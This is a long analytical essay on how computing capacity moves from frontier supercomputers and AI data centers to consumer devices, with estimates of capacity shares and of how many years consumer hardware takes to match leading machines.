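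The weakest part of Bell's law is its "once a decade" timetable, which is less convincing than his explanation of how small machines overtake large ones. Twelve years separate the PDP-8 from the Apple II, and thirty separate the Apple II from the iPhone. The Next Platform fills the gap with networked computing in the 1990s and cloud computing in the 2000s, and suggests generative AI for the 2020s. But cloud computing lets customers rent a machine and is not a cheaper kind of machine to own. With categories this loose, almost any decade would confirm the law.

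### Consumer parts in frontier machines

Bell's explanation also implies that consumer technology should end up inside the most powerful computers, because parts that sell in the millions improve faster than parts that sell in the hundreds. This began to happen on a large scale in the 1990s.

In 1994 managers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center wanted a $50,000 workstation that could process satellite data at a billion FLOP/s. Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker responded with Beowulf, a cluster of ordinary PCs. They used only mass-market hardware and freely available software, according to the Computer History Museum's *Beowulf-Class PC Clusters*. Ethernet, the standard office network, connected the PCs, and each worked on part of the problem. Such clusters often matched the performance of expensive systems at a fraction of the price. They were less suited to problems whose parts constantly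 need each other's results, because an office network is slow compared with the connections inside a supercomputer.

By 2005, more than half of the machines on the TOP500 list were clusters of this general kind, according to Route Fifty's *Donald Becker* (2005). The change was hard on specialist manufacturers. Bell counts more than 40 companies that started and failed between the mid-1980s and 2000 while trying to build large computers out of microprocessors. He also warns that clusters depend on consumers, because their parts would no longer be cheap without a mass market for PCs.

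The US Air Force's PlayStation 3 cluster, Condor, cost about $2 million and performed about 500 trillion calculations per second, which made it roughly the 35th fastest computer in the world in 2010. Mark Barnell, who directed the project, told Graham (2010), in *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read, correct input*, that the cheapest comparable supercomputers would cost $50 million to $80 million. Littell (2010), in *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer*, gives a smaller saving, of 10 to 20 times, and says the games market funded the research behind the hardware.

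Besides its consoles, Condor had 84 conventional servers, each coordinating about 20 consoles, and 168 GPUs. Barnell acknowledged that his team had chosen the hardware to suit particular jobs, such as recognizing damaged text, and that the top supercomputers could run applications Condor could not. His price comparison is therefore fair for those jobs but not for supercomputing in general.

GPUs had a much larger effect. To draw a game, a computer has to calculate the color of millions of points many times a second, and it can do most of that work in parallel. In Thompson and Spanuth's comparison, a typical GPU runs at about a third of a CPU's clock speed but does about 100 times as many calculations per cycle. Simulating the climate and training AI models also involve repeating simple arithmetic on large sets of numbers, so the same hardware suits them.

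By November 2012 Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the TOP500 with the help of Nvidia GPUs that had the same architecture as those in Apple's new MacBook Pro. Scott told Pavlus that the supercomputing market was too small to pay for such processors and that "millions and millions of gamers" supported their development.

In autumn 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with AlexNet, a neural network they had trained on two Nvidia gaming cards. The win set off the rush into modern AI. Nvidia later estimated that AlexNet ran more than 35 times as fast on a GPU as on a CPU. Researchers could use the cards this way because of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on its graphics chips. heise online's *Jensen Huang* reports that Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, credited the company's GeForce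 gaming cards in 2026, saying that "without GeForce, there would be no CUDA". He had a product to promote, but Scott had described the finances in much the same way in 2012, when gamers were still the main customers.

### Do specialized chips break the cycle?

Bell wrote in 2008 that "generality always wins". A single-purpose machine, such as a dedicated word processor, loses to a general-purpose computer that improves faster and can do the same job with software. Thompson and Spanuth agree that this was true for decades but argue that it stopped being true when CPU improvement slowed.

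"The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology" compares buying a specialized chip with continuing to buy ordinary CPUs. When CPU performance per dollar improves by 48% a year, it doubles in less than two years, so a specialized chip that is twice as fast soon loses its advantage. At 8% a year, the rate the paper uses for 2008 to 2013, the CPU takes nine years to catch up. The high cost of designing a specialized chip is then worth paying even if the company makes far fewer of them.

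| Speed advantage over a CPU | Chips needed to break even, CPUs improving 48% a year | Chips needed to break even, CPUs improving 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

As large customers leave for specialized chips, CPU makers lose money they would have spent on improvements. CPUs then improve even more slowly, and more customers leave. Ordinary users also have less reason to upgrade. Americans kept their smartphones for an average of 23 months in 2014 and 31 months in 2018. Chip factories also became so expensive that the number of companies able to make the most advanced chips fell from 25 in 2002–03 to four in 2014–16.

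Thompson and Spanuth expect computing to divide into a fast lane and a slow lane. AI would be in the fast lane because it gains a lot from specialized chips and needs huge numbers of them. The slow lane would include databases, which are hard to speed up this way, and scientists whose unusual calculations require only a few processors. Many small users might together need enough chips to justify a design but have no practical way to commission one together. Cloud companies could help by paying for the chips and renting them out.

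Nvidia's accounts support much of this. In the quarter to October 2025, the company took in $51.2 billion from data centers and $4.3 billion from gaming, according to Futurum's *NVIDIA Q3 FY 2026* (2025). Blackwood reports that a year later data centers brought in $107.6 billion, or 93% of revenue, and everything else about $8.2 billion. Nvidia now takes in a billion dollars from data centers in less than a day. Scott said developing a processor cost about that much, so Nvidia no longer needs gamers to pay for its designs.

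Money for further progress in chipmaking has not become scarce so far, though Thompson and Spanuth also thought it would. They cited a forecast that manufacturers would produce 5-nanometer chips at scale by 2026. (The number labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller is newer.) Apple was already selling iPhones with 5-nanometer chips in late 2020, and it moved to 3 nanometers in 2023. Phone buyers were still paying for the newest factories then, and AI companies have since added far more money.

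In 2012 supercomputers used a design that gamers had paid for, but now consumers often benefit from technology that AI companies pay for. In 2017 Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores, circuits for the matrix arithmetic that AI relies on, in a data-center chip. It put them in gaming cards the following year. In 2025 it announced Project DIGITS, a compact desktop machine for AI developers that uses its Grace Blackwell data-center technology (Nvidia, 2025).

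Some improvements in frontier machines do not reach consumers, however. Nvidia increasingly sells complete racks, and Blackwood notes that their useful speed depends more and more on networking, memory capacity, power and cooling. A better gaming card includes few of these improvements. Data centers also compete with consumers for memory chips, which are now in short supply.

Cheaper devices now have specialized AI circuits too. Apple has put one in its phone chips since 2017. In 2024 Microsoft began requiring PCs with its Copilot+ label to have an AI processor capable of at least 40 trillion operations per second, about a sixteenth of the A100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers. The circuit is part of a larger chip, so the manufacturer can spread its design cost over every device it sells. A popular phone sells tens of millions of units, far more than the 81,000 chips at which even a twofold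 speedup pays off in Thompson and Spanuth's model.

Consumer devices can therefore catch up despite specialization at tasks that many consumers want, such as graphics, photography and AI, but specialization favors those tasks over others. The graphics processors in Apple's chips, for example, cannot do the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists used the Cray-2 for. The CPU cores of Apple's M4 Pro still perform about a trillion 64-bit operations per second, roughly 500 times the Cray-2's peak speed.

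## How is the spread measured, and how much computing do consumers hold?

Nobody keeps count of the world's computing capacity. The last detailed inventory ends in 2007, and the best recent data cover only AI chips in data centers. Combining those data with rough numbers for phones, PCs and consoles suggests that at the end of 2025 consumer devices had about 60% of the combined capacity for 8-bit operations and more than 80% for 32-bit operations. People leave their devices idle most of the time, though, so consumers probably accounted for a much smaller share of the computing actually done.

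### The inventory for 1986 to 2007

Martin Hilbert and Priscila López compiled the inventory. Their 2011 paper covers 60 technologies, from vinyl records to supercomputers, and draws on more than 1,100 sources. They explained and slightly revised the results in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2012).

For computing, they multiplied the number of each kind of device in use by its speed. Because a PC from 2003 was slower than one from 2007, they gave each year's purchases their own speed. They filled gaps by interpolation. Where they lacked figures for particular countries, they used one profile for the mostly rich members of the OECD and another for all other countries. They measured speed in instructions per second because most of the available statistics did, and they did not adjust for better software.

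Hilbert and López sorted computers into two groups. General-purpose computers do what their users choose. This group contains PCs, servers and mainframes, supercomputers, games consoles, mobile phones and pocket calculators. Application-specific computers do a fixed job inside another device. Hilbert and López included three kinds: microcontrollers, which run appliances; signal processors, which convert sound and pictures in phones and cameras; and graphics chips. They left out many others, so the totals for this group are minimums.

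| Year | General-purpose (instructions per second) | Both groups (instructions per second) | General-purpose share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ | 7.3 × 10¹⁴ | 41% |
| 1993 | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 20% |
| 2000 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 16% |
| 2007 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 3% |

The two papers give different growth rates for the same period. In 2011 Hilbert and López reported 58% a year for general-purpose computers and 83% for application-specific ones, and in 2012 they reported 61% and 86%. The rates differ because the earlier ones are per person and the later ones are for total capacity, which grew faster as the world's population grew. The abstract of the 2011 paper omits "per person", so people often cite 58% as the growth rate of total capacity.

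In 1986 pocket calculators had 41% of general-purpose capacity, which by coincidence is also the general-purpose share of the total that year. By 2000 PCs had 86%. Consoles and phones then reduced the PC's share. For 2007, Hilbert and López also weighted each device by the hours people used it:

| Device | Share of general-purpose capacity, 2007 | Share weighted by hours of use |
|---|---|---|
| PCs, including laptops | 66% | 52% |
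| Games consoles | 25% | 20% |
| Mobile phones and handheld organizers | 6% | 13% |
| Servers and mainframes | 3% | 11% |
| Supercomputers | 0.3% | 4% |
| Pocket calculators | 0.03% | 0% |

Naik (2014), who compiled research notes on the world's computing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reverses the supercomputer and calculator shares. That cannot be right, because weighting by use could multiply supercomputers' share by at most about 17, which would raise it from 0.03% to 0.5%, not 4%.

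PCs, consoles, phones and calculators together had about 97% of general-purpose capacity in 2007, although many of the PCs were in offices. General-purpose machines had by then fallen to 3% of total capacity, almost entirely because of graphics chips, which had 97% of application-specific capacity. Most of those chips were in people's own PCs, drawing what was on the screen, yet Hilbert and López concluded that computers could process far more information among themselves than people could process with them.

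Hilbert and López did not class graphics chips as general-purpose because users could not change what the chips did, which was fair until Nvidia released CUDA in 2007. Including graphics chips raises the general-purpose share in 2007 from 3% to about 97%. The reported decline in that share is therefore weak evidence of whether people were gaining or losing computing capacity.

### Later estimates

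No later inventory has the same scope, and people still rely on this one. *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs* (DeLong, 2026) cites it while comparing a high-end home Mac, which does about 10¹⁴ operations per second, with a guess of 10¹³ for the whole world in 1986. Hilbert and López's figure is 30 times that guess, so the Mac would equal about a third of the world's general-purpose capacity that year, if we ignore the difference in units.

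In 2014, Naik extended the old growth rates and guessed that all the world's computers, running at full capacity, could do 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP/s. The forecasting group AI Impacts objected in *Global computing capacity* that even the low end would cost more than 13% of the world's yearly economic output.

AI Impacts estimated computing capacity from spending on hardware. It assumed that people bought $300 billion to $1,500 billion of hardware a year, that a billion FLOP/s cost $3, and that hardware lasted three years. After some adjustments, its low estimate for the end of 2015 was 7.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, less than Hilbert and López had counted for 2007. AI Impacts then raised its range to between 2 × 10²⁰ and 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. It was surprised that even the top of that range implied growth of only 25% a year since 2007, and it has since marked the page with these estimates as out of date. Part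 of the discrepancy between the two sources may come from equating instructions with FLOP.

The *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), from China's state-run research institute CAICT, puts the world's computing capacity in 2020 at 429 exaflop/s on 32-bit numbers. This total combines six years of server and AI chip shipments with supercomputers taken mainly from the TOP500, and leaves out PCs and phones. The paper equates one exaflop/s with about two million ordinary laptops, so about 860 million laptops would have matched the total.

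Official totals can also differ enormously from rankings. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry claimed 1,882 exaflop/s, more than 6,000 times the country's total on the TOP500 list. This implies a TOP500 total of about 0.3 exaflop/s. Two months later the list included the LineShine supercomputer, at 2.2 exaflop/s, and that one owner's submission cut the ratio to roughly 750. The two totals were only loosely comparable anyway, because the TOP500 test uses 64-bit numbers and AI chips get most of their speed from much shorter ones.

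### Who owns AI chips, and who uses them

The data on AI data centers are much newer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates how the world's AI chips are divided among large companies. Chipmakers rarely publish sales by customer, so Epoch AI first estimates how many chips they sold and then who bought them.

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia, the largest seller, has sold by dividing its revenue from AI hardware by the estimated price of each model. This gives 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 2.5 million of the newer Blackwell generation up to October 2025. The method seems to work fairly well, since Nvidia's chief executive put the numbers at 4 million and 3 million.

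Nvidia has said that its biggest cloud customers provide about half of its data-center revenue, and Epoch AI next uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. For 2024, it attributes 21% of the total to Microsoft, 11% to Meta, and 8% each to Amazon and Google. It then compares the results with what the companies spent on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing budget, which seems unlikely, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies and Huawei's to Chinese companies as a group. Finally, it runs the model many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median.

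Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers, counting Oracle, owned 63% of AI chip capacity in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. The same five provide only slightly more than half of Nvidia's data-center revenue, so chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves must explain much of the difference. Google alone owned about a quarter of all AI chip capacity.

Epoch AI lists technology companies as the owners of some data centers that outside investors partly own. The estimates leave out chips smuggled into China. They also count a chip once the chipmaker records the sale, which may be months before anyone switches it on.

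Many of the heaviest users own almost nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rent nearly all their computing capacity from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates separately what five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
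| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The evidence behind these numbers varies a lot. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, and Epoch AI used the mix of chips Nvidia was selling to estimate how many that represented. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gives a similar figure, 1.64 million. For Anthropic, the main source is a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, so Epoch AI allows for a larger error. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how each company divides its hardware among its AI laboratory, advertising and cloud customers.

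The five medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. The five developers would then have used 38% to 51% of the running chips. Epoch AI judges that they used less than half. Much of the rest probably ran systems that choose posts and advertisements, models from smaller developers, and AI for images, biology or robots.

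None of these data include consumer devices. Epoch AI excludes even Nvidia's gaming cards, which some AI researchers use. The hyperscalers have 71% of AI chips for data centers but a much smaller share of all the world's computing capacity.

### A rough estimate for consumers

Estimating consumer capacity requires the number of devices in use and a typical speed for each kind. GSMA counts 4.8 billion people who use mobile internet on their own device, and this is a reasonable stand-in for the number of smartphones. Every other number in this table is an assumption, with low and high values in brackets.

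| Device | In use (billions) | 32-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 4.8 (4.3–5.5) | 0.7 (0.35–1.2) | 8 (2–15) |
| PCs without a graphics card | 1.2 (1.0–1.5) | 1 (0.5–1.5) | 4 (2–10) |
| PCs with a graphics card | 0.2 (0.15–0.3) | 8 (5–12) | 80 (30–150) |
| Games consoles | 0.2 (0.15–0.3) | 4 (2–6) | 10 (4–20) |

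The 32-bit speed for phones is about twice that of the mid-range Snapdragon chip in Chen's list and less than a third of the iPhone 16 Pro's. The speed for PCs without a graphics card is twice what CAICT assumed for a laptop in 2021. The 8-bit speeds include the contribution of AI circuits, which newer phones and graphics cards have but many older devices lack.

The 20 million H100-equivalents in data centers can perform 4 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second, at 1,979 trillion each. An H100 performs only about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so the 32-bit total is at most 1.3 × 10²¹ per second. It is probably lower, because newer AI chips have even more of their circuitry devoted to short numbers.

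| End of 2025 | 32-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer devices (operations per second) | 7 × 10²¹ (3–14 × 10²¹) | 6 × 10²² (1.6–15 × 10²²) |
| AI chips in data centers (operations per second) | at most 1.3 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²² |
| Consumer share of the two | 84% (70–91%) | 61% (28–79%) |
| Five largest hyperscalers' share of the two | 11% | 28% |

The ends of each range assume that all the guesses are wrong in the same direction, so the true value is probably well inside the range. The estimate includes office PCs, which are not consumer devices, and leaves out tablets, televisions and cars. It also leaves out ordinary servers, whose capacity CAICT put at about 0.3 × 10²¹ operations per second in 2020.

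An independent calculation gives a similar 32-bit total. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) estimated 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, with a range of 1.4 to 7.8 × 10²¹, from sales of graphics chips, their price-performance and a guess that they last about six years. This appears to include the graphics processors in phones and ordinary PCs, and consumers would have held most of it. Almost three years of newer devices could plausibly account for the rise to 7 × 10²¹.

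If data-center capacity grew 2.6-fold during 2026, the rate Epoch AI estimates, it would now be about 52 million H100-equivalents. Consumers' share of 8-bit capacity would be around 37% if their devices stayed the same. They have therefore probably lost their majority by this measure, although they would still have 59% at the high end of the range.

### Precision, memory and idle time

The gap between consumer and data-center chips depends on numerical precision. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, does about 83 trillion 32-bit operations per second, more than an H100. For 16-bit operations, Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026) lists the gaming card at 165 trillion per second and the H100 at 989 trillion, six times as many. The same list's figure for the older RTX 3090, 35.6 trillion, leaves out the matrix circuits that its figure for the 4090 includes, which exaggerates the newer card's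 advantage over the older one.

The classification problem from 2007 recurs with phones' AI circuits, which are quite specialized and which apps can reach only through software that the phone's maker controls. If one leaves out these circuits and assumes that a phone's graphics processor does 1.4 trillion 8-bit operations per second, consumers' share at the end of 2025 falls from 61% to about 43%.

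*Back to Bits* (2025) argues that FLOP counts no longer describe such different machines well, and proposes measuring how much information a computer's output carries about its input. This measure handles differences in precision well, but applying it worldwide would require knowing what all those machines are working on.

Phones and PCs have far more memory in total than AI chips, but it is split among billions of devices. If the average phone has 6 GB and the average PC 12 GB, phones and PCs have about 46 billion GB between them. AI chips have about 1.6 billion GB, at the 80 GB per H100 listed in *Hardware Assumptions and Units*. An AI model with 70 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 140 GB. Two H100s can hold it, but an RTX 4090 has only 24 GB and a phone far less.

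Joining consumer devices together helps only with some kinds of work, partly because home internet connections are slow. An H100 can exchange data with its neighbors in the same server at about 900 GB per second, 72,000 times the speed of a 100-megabit home connection. Joined devices can do well on problems that split into independent parts. Naik notes that in 2014, volunteers' computers in Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, reached 18 petaflop/s, over half the speed of the fastest supercomputer. Training a large AI model is much harder to divide this way.

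Accounting for idle time changes consumers' share the most. Hilbert and López estimated that people used only 6% to 9% of the available capacity of general-purpose computers, even counting a PC as fully busy whenever someone was sitting at it. If consumers now use 7% of their capacity and data centers use 70%, consumers' share of the computing done would be 13% for 8-bit operations and 34% for 32-bit operations. The 70% is a guess, but only the ratio between the two rates affects these shares, and a company that has paid tens of thousands of dollars for a chip has good reason to keep it busy.

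Idle time also explains how an AI service can feel so powerful when each user's share of its computing capacity is small. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used roughly half its computing capacity in 2025 to serve about a billion people. Divided equally, that half comes to 1.7 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each user, about a fifth of what the typical phone in the estimate above can do. But few users ask a question in the same second, so each can use far more than an equal share while waiting for an answer.

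### Comparing the measures

Counting devices is the simplest way to measure the spread of computing, and the best way to find out who has none, but it doesn't measure how capable the devices are. In 2007 the world had 3.4 billion mobile phones, yet they held only 6% of general-purpose computing capacity. Games consoles held four times as much, though there were far fewer of them.

Capacity per person corrects for this. By Hilbert and López's count, it rose from about 60,000 instructions per second in 1986 to almost a billion in 2007. But this average can hide great inequality, because a new supercomputer raises it even if only one laboratory may use the machine. The typical person's device, or the device of someone in the poorest fifth, would better indicate ordinary access, but the inventories lack that detail.

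Consumers' share of total computing capacity is the natural measure for comparing them with institutions, but it depends heavily on definitions, as the graphics chips of 2007 show. A share is close to meaningless unless it comes with a stated precision and a list of what it includes.

The hyperscalers' 71% is the combined share of the five largest owners, which is a simple concentration index. It would be the same whether each of the five owned 14.2% or one owned 67% and the others 1% each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use, separates these cases by adding the squares of all the owners' percentage shares. The five would contribute 1,008 points in the first case and 4,493 in the second. Neither index measures who uses the chips. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the running AI chips at the end of 2025 but barely appears in an index of owners.

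Of these measures, only the price of a fixed amount of computing reflects what people could use without owning it. According to Epoch AI, renting an H100 for a year cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. At peak speed, an H100 can do as many 8-bit operations in an hour as the typical phone could do in ten days. Price also reacts fastest to a shortage. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, while the speed of the chips already in data centers didn't change. But price doesn't show how many people are able to rent.

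## How many years pass before a consumer device matches a frontier machine?

PCs took 15 to 19 years to match the peak speeds of three leading supercomputers, the Cray-1, the Cray-2 and ASCI Red. Phones took 26 to 31 years to match the two Crays and have not yet matched ASCI Red. The largest AI clusters have recently improved so much faster than consumer devices that the time these devices need to match them grows by more than a year every year.

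### The formula

Let F(s) be the speed of the frontier machine at date s, and C(s) the speed of the best consumer device at the same date. If devices improve at a continuous rate gC, a new device L years later has a speed of C(s) × e^(gC × L). It matches the old frontier machine when this equals F(s), which gives

L = ln(F(s) / C(s)) / gC

The lag between a frontier machine and a consumer device that matches it is the number of times device speed must double, multiplied by the time each doubling takes. A frontier machine 1,000 times as fast as a device is about ten doublings ahead. If devices double in speed every two years, they need about 20 years to match it.

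The frontier improves too, at a rate gF, so the lag changes by (gF − gC) / gC years each year. It stays constant if both improve equally fast. Suppose the speed of frontier machines doubles every 9 months and that of devices every 24 months. After a year, the newest frontier machine is 2.5 times as fast as the old one and the best device is 1.4 times as fast as before, so the ratio between them has grown by a factor of 1.8. Devices need another 1.7 years to make up that factor, so they match the newer frontier machine about 2.7 years after they match the older one.

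Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the leading AI supercomputers had doubled in speed about every nine months since 2019, which is a realistic rate for AI. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the AI computing capacity added each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. That also means doubling in about nine months, but it describes chips spread over many data centers rather than one machine.

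The results are very different for traditional supercomputers. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) found that the leading machine's speed grew 1.89-fold a year between 1993 and 2014. Growth was much slower between 2013 and 2026, with the top speed rising from 34 petaflop/s to LineShine's 2,198.

| Frontier | Time to double | Yearly change in the lag, if devices double every 24 months |
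|---|---|---|
| TOP500 leaders, 1993–2014 | 13 months | +0.8 years |
| TOP500 leaders, 2013–2026 | 26 months | −0.1 years |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 9 months | +1.7 years |

Frontier machines improve because chips get faster and because their owners buy more chips, but consumers benefit only from the faster chips. Strohmaier and colleagues found that the speed of each processor in new supercomputers grew about 45% a year, while the number of processors grew 29% a year until 2008 and only 7% a year after that. If consumer devices improve as fast as supercomputer processors, the lag grows only because supercomputers use more processors. On that assumption, it grew by about 0.7 years per year before 2008 (ln 1.29 / ln 1.45) and by about 0.2 years per year afterwards.

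Electricity helps explain why supercomputers stopped growing so quickly. In *The Low-power Architecture Approach Towards Exascale Computing*, Rajovic, Puzovic and colleagues (2011) calculated that the trend would produce an exaflop/s machine in 2018, but that it might need 500 megawatts when the realistic limit was 20. Frontier became the first machine on the TOP500 list to reach that speed in 2022. The Next Platform (2019) reports that Strohmaier blamed the lasting slowdown on the end of Dennard scaling. AI companies have since started adding chips rapidly again, because they are willing to pay for the electricity. Epoch AI attributes the growth of AI supercomputers about equally to more chips and faster chips, so even if consumer devices improved as fast as AI chips, the time they take to match a frontier machine would grow by about a year every year.

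In 2024, xAI switched on a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Its peak speed on 16-bit numbers was about 600,000 times that of an RTX 4090, then the fastest gaming card. That is 19 doublings, so if the speed of gaming cards doubled every 24 months, one would match the cluster after 38 years, in about 2062. The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. Nvidia's top gaming cards went from 4.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second in 2013 to 105 trillion in 2025, doubling about every 31 months. At that rate the lag would be 50 years.

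### Real cases, compared at 64 bits

Scientists used the early supercomputers for 64-bit arithmetic, so a fair comparison uses the consumer device's 64-bit speed too. The table lists the first devices whose peak speed matched each machine's, with the lag in years from when the machine first led the field.

| Frontier machine | 64-bit peak (operations per second) | PC or graphics card | Console | Phone |
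|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 (1976) | 160 million | Pentium Pro PC, 1995 (19) | GameCube and Xbox, 2001 (25) | iPhone, 2007 (31) |
| Cray-2 (1985) | 1.95 billion | 1 GHz Athlon PC, 2000 (15) | Xbox 360, 2005 (20) | LG Optimus 2X, 2011 (26) |
| ASCI Red (1997) | 1.45 trillion | Radeon HD 7990, 2013 (16) | none yet | none yet |
| ASCI White (2000) | 12.3 trillion | none yet | none yet | none yet |
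| Earth Simulator (2002) | 41 trillion | none yet | none yet | none yet |

The figures for the Crays and the Pentium Pro come from Dongarra's *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software* (2001). The paper also lists a 1.2 GHz Athlon at two operations per clock cycle, which gives the 1 GHz Athlon a peak of 2 billion operations per second. The other device speeds follow from manufacturers' specifications.

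The length of the gap depends on the starting date. The Cray-1 was the world's fastest computer until 1982, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Cray-1 Supercomputer*. If we count from that year, a PC matched it after 13 years rather than 19.

The first iPhone is the least certain match. Longbottom's *Cray 1 Supercomputer Performance Comparisons With Home Computers Phones and Tablets* reports results for the first Raspberry Pi, which had the same kind of processor as that iPhone. The Pi scored 42 million operations per second on Linpack, the equation-solving test behind the TOP500, compared with 27 million for the Cray-1. The iPhone's processor ran at 412 MHz and the Pi's at 700 MHz, so the iPhone would probably have scored about 25 million, just short of the Cray.

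The match between the iPad 2 and the Cray-2 is also close. The Optimus 2X used Nvidia's Tegra 2, which had a peak of 2 billion operations per second and was, according to Rajovic and colleagues, one of the first multicore ARM chips to offer 64-bit arithmetic. The iPad 2 had two cores of the same type, but Dongarra's group had tested only one of them when it estimated the tablet's speed, according to insideHPC. The tablet matched only the four-processor Cray-2, as the University of Tennessee noted, and an eight-processor version had a peak of 3.9 billion operations per second.

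After matching ASCI Red, gaming cards stopped catching up with frontier machines in 64-bit arithmetic. The Radeon HD 7990, which had two graphics chips, peaked at about 2 trillion 64-bit operations per second. Nvidia's RTX 5090, from 2025, reaches only about 1.6 trillion, because games and AI rarely need 64-bit numbers and Nvidia devotes little of the chip to them. When performance stalls or falls like this, gC in the formula is zero or negative and the lag has no finite value. Nvidia's $3,000 Titan V, sold mainly to researchers from 2017, reached about 7 trillion, which beat ASCI White's Linpack score of 4.9 trillion but not its peak. Ordinary processors are still improving at 64-bit work, though. AMD's 16-core Ryzen 9 9950X, from 2024, can do about 2 trillion operations per second.

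Phones must also run on little power. *Opportunities and Challenges for Next Generation Computing* (2020) describes what would follow if a petaflop/s machine that needs 500 kilowatts, such as the Cray XK7, shrank over 30 years as 1980s supercomputers had. Getting it under 10 watts requires a 50,000-fold improvement in energy efficiency, or nearly 16 doublings, one every 23 months. The most efficient supercomputer in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) would need about 14 kilowatts for a petaflop/s. Since 2012, when the XK7 machine Titan led the TOP500 list, efficiency has doubled only about every 31 months. If that continues, a phone could reach a petaflop/s in the early 2050s, roughly 40 years after Titan.

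### Comparisons that mix precisions

The iPhone 17 is very unlikely to reach ASCI Red's speed of 1.45 trillion 64-bit operations per second, since even the CPU cores of Apple's larger M4 Pro manage only about 1 trillion. The Hackaday discussion quotes 2.073 trillion for the iPhone 17, but that figure is for numbers shorter than 64 bits.

Comparing speeds at different precisions causes even bigger mistakes with graphics cards. In 2002 the Earth Simulator scored 35.9 trillion operations per second on Linpack, which uses 64-bit numbers. The RTX 3090, a gaming card released 18 years later, does only about 0.56 trillion at that precision. Its 32-bit rate is 64 times higher, at 35.6 trillion, but is not comparable with the Earth Simulator's score. Ordinary processors slow down much less at 64 bits. Longbottom's 2021 laptop reached 326 billion operations per second on 32-bit numbers and 161 billion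 on 64-bit ones.

The term "single precision" causes some of the confusion. It usually means 32 bits, but Dongarra points out that on a Cray it meant 64 bits, which was already full precision. Two "single precision" scores may therefore come from calculations on numbers of different lengths.

Benchmark results also depend on software, so old ones can mislead. In 2010 Slashdot's *Mobile Phones vs. Supercomputers of the Past* repeated a claim that a modified Motorola Droid phone, at 52 million operations per second, was more than 15 times as fast as the Cray-1's processor. Dongarra lists the Cray-1S, a later version, at 12 million in a 1983 test and 27 million with a newer compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. By those figures, the phone was about two to four times as fast. In Longbottom's tests, the Linpack result for one 800 MHz tablet processor rose from 11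 million to 101 million operations per second, mostly because later software used its floating-point hardware properly.

However, requiring 64-bit hardware can be too strict. A computer can do most of a calculation with numbers shorter than 64 bits, then correct the result until it is as accurate as a 64-bit one. With this method El Capitan, the second-fastest machine on the June 2026 TOP500 list, solved a system of equations 9.6 times as fast as with 64-bit arithmetic alone. LineShine gained only a factor of 3.6 and came fourth on this test. The method can also help a gaming card, but only on problems that allow such corrections, and a fair comparison would let the supercomputer use it too.

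### What peak speed leaves out

The Cray-1 averaged 11.9 million operations per second, about 7% of its peak, on 24 short calculations that represent typical scientific work. Its speeds ranged from 1.2 million to 82 million. Longbottom found that a 100 MHz Pentium from 1994 was the first PC to match the Cray's average. PCs caught up a year earlier by this measure than by peak speed because the Cray was slow at calculations that did not suit its design.

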